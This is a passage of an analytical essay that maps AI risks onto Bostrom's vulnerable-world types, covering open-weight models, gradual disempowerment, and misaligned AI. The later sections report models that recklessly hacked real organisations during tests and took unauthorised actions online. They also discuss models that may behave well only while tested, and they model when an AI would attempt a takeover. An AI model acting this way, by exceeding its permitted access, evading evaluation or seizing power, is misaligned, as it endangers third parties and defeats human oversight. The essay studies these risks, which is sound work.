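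It is too early to know whether the secret will last. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so the secret has to last about seven months to protect them and longer to protect slower organizations. A Type-1 discovery would be harder to contain because a recipe for mass killing might have no defense, whereas weak encryption has a known replacement. Without a defense, the secret would have to last indefinitely.

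### Access, defense and open models

Developers currently rely on restricting access to dangerous abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the model at launch to defensive tasks, such as checking code for flaws, and planned to give trusted users broader access later. This gives defenders a head start. During testing, the model found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

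Software defenses are easier to spread than biological ones. A company can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines, but people have to manufacture every vaccine dose and install every air filter. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing by stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and fitting indoor spaces with germ-killing ultraviolet light.

Screening DNA orders also puts a physical checkpoint between an AI's design and a living organism. Chan and colleagues warn that screening systems often look for sequences similar to known threats, and that AI can design sequences that work the same way but look different. Screening therefore also has to identify what a sequence does.

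Access controls fail once somebody publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. Its developer can't take it back or monitor how people use it. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of the tools the surveyors considered potentially dangerous were fully open. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps only partly. After developers left viruses that infect humans out of one model's data, other researchers added some back and recovered a modest part of the missing ability.

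The AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities in 2025. It has since found a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. If the gap is similar in biology, restrictions on the best models would delay wider access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach approval after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

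## AI harm that accumulates and AI harm that nobody foresees

AI could also do enormous harm without an arms race or a malicious user. Millions of people and companies might each hand over a little more work to AI every year until nobody could take it back, which would resemble a Type-2b vulnerability. Or a developer might release a system that it mistakenly believed to be safe, which would resemble a Type-0 vulnerability.

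### How people could lose control of their institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mainly because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear, and each step toward that point would benefit whoever took it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can move faster than a competitor that waits for human approval. It can also copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, without years of training or a minimum wage. The change also speeds up when people expect it, because they have less reason to learn a skill that a machine may soon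 have.

Governments have similar reasons, since AI officials would work around the clock and wouldn't build rival centers of power, and AI soldiers under firm control wouldn't refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that failing to adopt superior military AI may look irresponsible from a national security perspective. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Full automation would remove the kind of judgment Petrov used when he called the 1983 missile warning a false alarm.

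Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely result to states that rely on oil revenue. Such governments need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive, and it could use a police force of machines to suppress protests, which have historically been people's last resort.

Culture could change too. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out because the communities that adopted them failed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* singles out for praise the argument that a culture would no longer have to keep people productive, or even alive, once AI had made their labor obsolete.

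Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. If the state gave everyone an income from AI profits, people would escape poverty but would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners' incentives cause the problem.

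### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) places slow dangers of this kind in the broader category of accumulative risk. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. A decisive risk, by contrast, is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

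Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation obstructs the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This story ends in visible ruin, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe might run smoothly without serving people. It also needs a trigger, which in her example is a deliberate attack on the power grids. The slow weakening resembles Type-2b, but the attack could come from a hostile state or a small group, and stopping it would take different measures.

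Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. She doesn't need to show that recovery would be impossible to establish a Type-2b vulnerability, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation doesn't require permanent damage.

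### Checking the argument against the definition

A Type-2b vulnerability needs a great many actors, an incentive for each of them, slight damage from each action and a devastating total.

Most of the actors are individually insignificant, as in Type-2b. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. But a large government that automated its army, or one of the few companies that build the leading models, could do a sizeable share of the damage alone. That part of the problem is closer to Type-2a, and agreements among a few governments and companies could address it.

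The incentives fit well. Refusing to use AI becomes a greater disadvantage as customers, suppliers and friends come to rely on it. The pressure to use it therefore grows, as the pressure does in "runaway mob", and intervening is again easiest early on.

The slight damage from each action is harder to find. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but at 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean up to 100,000 severe cases daily. These cases don't simply add up to a loss of control over institutions. The study describes the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The damage comes when an institution removes people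 from decisions and can no longer bring them back. The study also notes that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself. For example, an accountant who uses AI to check a tax return takes no power from anyone.

Whether the accumulated harm counts as devastation depends on how far the process goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose that human-directed activity starts at 90 per cent of the economy and grows 2 per cent a year, while AI-directed activity starts at 10 per cent and grows 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, human-directed activity is 2.7 times its original size but makes up only 17 per cent of the economy. GDP is 14 times its original size and nobody has died early, so this outcome is far from meeting either of Bostrom's thresholds.

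In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. If more than 15 per cent of the world's population died as a result, this would count as devastation even if GDP kept rising.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three outcomes that Bales distinguishes. AI systems might dominate people, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Incapacitation is the most likely of the three to kill people on the scale Bostrom requires. Domination and disenfranchisement could last forever without meeting either of his thresholds.

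Bostrom's alternative version of the hypothesis, which sets the threshold at existential catastrophe, would cover a permanent loss of control. But permanence is hard to establish in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing over decisions doesn't prove the loss is permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, leave disempowerment out of their classification of loss-of-control events because it is so uncertain.

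Gradual disempowerment therefore has most of the structure of Type-2b, but only its harsher form is a Type-2b vulnerability as Bostrom defines the term.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

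He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government keeps tight control over its economy, so neither would necessarily follow the American path. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back will fall behind. How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage. If AI-directed activity in the example above grew at 3 per cent instead of 10, the human share would still be about 85 per cent after 50 years.

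The Luddites are a less encouraging precedent than Jedlička suggests, because their direct impact was short-lived and the government used soldiers against them. Those soldiers could have refused to obey, which machines might not do. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed before governments automated their security forces. It could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of superintelligence, and he imagines open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

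A Type-2b vulnerability can persist even when everyone understands it, because each actor still gains by continuing the harmful behavior. This weakens another objection, that if AI systems were wise and faithfully served their users, people could ask them whether a policy was leading to disempowerment and choose another if it was. Such warnings would help if ignorance were the main problem, but a company that received one would still face the same competitors.

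The usual remedy for a Type-2b vulnerability is to tax the harmful action. A tax on AI labor would slow the replacement of workers, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI for revenue and less dependent on its citizens. Limiting which decisions institutions may hand over to AI would avoid this problem but would be harder to enforce. Kulveit and colleagues also want better measurements, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. With these, people could see whether they were losing control while there was still time to act.

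### Harm that shows only late

In early 2026, Gulan Media asked Bostrom whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026). He thought AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a possible stage of civilization-destroying vulnerability. He found information systems harder to judge, because any vulnerability they created might take a while to appear.

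His example was social media. If it were slowly pushing public discussion toward some insane or violent state, people might not notice until late in the process. Even if they noticed some decline, they might not know how far it would go. He stressed that he was not calling this likely.

The example has the same structure as Bostrom's delayed version of the CFC scenario, in which the damage stays invisible while its cause builds up. It also shows how a slow harm with many contributors could be Type-0. Suppose a well-coordinated world had studied social media and approved it, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Better coordination would not have prevented the harm, even though billions of people took part. The case would be Type-2b only if people knew enough about the harm to want everyone to stop.

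Bostrom was asked whether he feared a sudden breakthrough or a slow accumulation of power, and said he expected rapid developments. He still listed problems from competition among many AI-powered organizations as a separate class of risk, alongside misaligned systems and human misuse. If he is right about the speed, gradual disempowerment may have little time to unfold before superintelligence arrives. But competition between faster systems could also compress decades of gradual change into a few years.

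### Can a danger be hidden if people have predicted it?

People have long worried about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. Kasirzadeh traces the idea of machines dominating humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about giving machines purposes that conflict with human wishes. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might eliminate people to stop them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material.

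AI could be a Type-0 vulnerability even though its general danger is well known, because Type-0 requires only that the people who go ahead misjudge the particular technology after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous and still overlooked the lithium-7's contribution to the yield. Similarly, a developer could know that AI systems can be misaligned and wrongly conclude that its own system was not.

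Testing may not correct the mistake. If a flaw appears once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. After release, 100 million tasks would trigger it about 100 times. The chance of finding the flaw could be even lower if the system behaved differently during testing. Bostrom said in the interview that leading models had begun to realise they might have reason to do this.

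The type then depends on what coordinated developers would have done. Suppose they would accept at most a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. If a company estimates the chance at 5 per cent and launches because a rival is close behind, the case is Type-2a, since coordinated developers would have waited. If everyone puts the chance at one in a million when it is really 50 per cent, coordinated developers would also have launched, so the case is Type-0.

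A race between developers can also cause the mistake. A company in a hurry might skip six months of tests that would have revealed the flaw, then launch its system believing it was safe. Coordinated developers would have run the tests and stopped, so this is still Type-2a, even though nobody knowingly took a large risk. It would be Type-0 only if the flaw would have gone undetected even in the unhurried testing that coordinated developers would have done.

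A risk that a united world knowingly accepts is harder to classify. Humanity might agree to a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe because it expected superintelligence to cure diseases and prevent other disasters. If the catastrophe happened, coordination would not have failed, but the risk would not have been hidden either. Type-0 is the nearest fit because Bostrom's wording allows for bad luck. The usual remedy for Type-0 is more caution, which here would mean persuading people to accept less risk, since better information might not change their minds.

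### Models that broke into real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a small case of harm that nobody intended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic explained in a longer assessment in September that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

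Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also signed an agreement for the evaluation group METR to investigate independently.

The September assessment added a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed it at first. The company widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

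The incidents look like a small-scale version of Type-0. A well-coordinated world would also want to know how well its AI systems can hack, and would probably have run the same tests, believing they were isolated. The harm fell far short of devastation, and the company could correct the mistake afterwards, which might be impossible with a far more capable system.

The four cases combine a human mistake with a model's misbehavior, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The model's contribution is clearer in a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

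Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These similar failures weaken the protection that several laboratories might get from checking one another's judgment. In the earlier example of ten laboratories voting on an experiment, a majority vote worked well because their errors were independent, but developers that build and test their systems in similar ways may make the same mistake.

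Training can also have effects that specialists don't expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a long-outdated OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The data contained nothing else harmful, yet the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Before publication, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, and these researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow change in training can create a hidden risk, though the team found this one with a few simple questions.

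### An AI that acts for itself

In all these cases, Bostrom treats people as the actors and AI as something they build or use. This view becomes harder to maintain as AI systems make plans and carry them out, because his default condition covers only human motives. A machine with its own aims can be fitted into the types in three ways.

| How to treat the AI | Nearest type | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
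| A tool that fails | Type-0, or Type-2a if a race led people to use it | Better testing and tight limits on what it can do |
| A member of the apocalyptic residual | Type-1 | Constant monitoring, and training that changes its aims |
| A powerful actor with incentives | Type-2a | Institutions strong enough to restrain it, and reasons for it to cooperate |

Treating the AI as a faulty tool keeps responsibility with the people who built it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough power that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. They therefore think that the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and that people would have to keep it permanently in check. This is close to what Bostrom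 means by stabilizing a vulnerable world.

Unlike a bomb with a design error, however, an AI might behave well until the inspectors leave. Its influence can also grow after the tests are over. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops questioning its advice. Testers might correctly find before release that no single answer could do much harm, but miss the power that the system would gain through thousands of conversations.

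A hostile AI could be called a new member of the apocalyptic residual because punishment might not deter it. But members of the residual accept serious harm to themselves, whereas the paperclip machine would destroy civilization because doing so helped it make paperclips.

The risk is also distributed differently when AI systems are copies of one another. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of having destructive aims, and a million copies with the same aims are running. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies would be hostile and a 1 per cent chance that all of them would. Among a million independent people with the same odds, about 10,000 would almost certainly be hostile. The average is 10,000 in both cases, but police who could handle attackers appearing a few at a time might be helpless against a million at once.

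Copying also makes it easier to change the attackers' motives, which Bostrom expected to help little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Developers can retrain a single model and replace every copy under their control. They can also record everything those copies do without asking people to wear cameras. Both measures fail once somebody steals or publishes the model.

The third approach treats the AI as Bostrom treats a state. Many different goals would give it similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, so it could have ordinary incentives to seize power without wishing to destroy. Suppose it values complete control at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.3. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. People could lower that chance through security and monitoring, or make cooperation more valuable to the AI. If cooperation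 were worth 0.6, the AI would need a chance above 60 per cent.

Bostrom said in the interview that if AI systems had persistent goals, people would have moral and prudential reasons to take their interests seriously. The calculation suggests one prudential reason. But the approach works only if the AI wants something that people can safely give it and expects them to keep their promises. A treaty between governments would not bind the AI, though it could stop governments from giving such a system control of weapons or power grids.

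The evidence from 2026 mostly supports treating current models as faulty tools rather than as actors with their own aims, since Anthropic found recklessness in its four cases but no concealment. The distinction matters most when a system behaves badly and then passes its next test. Passing suggests that the repair worked if the system is a faulty tool, but an actor with its own aims may have passed because it recognized the test. Its developers would then need to restrict its access even though they could no longer find anything wrong.
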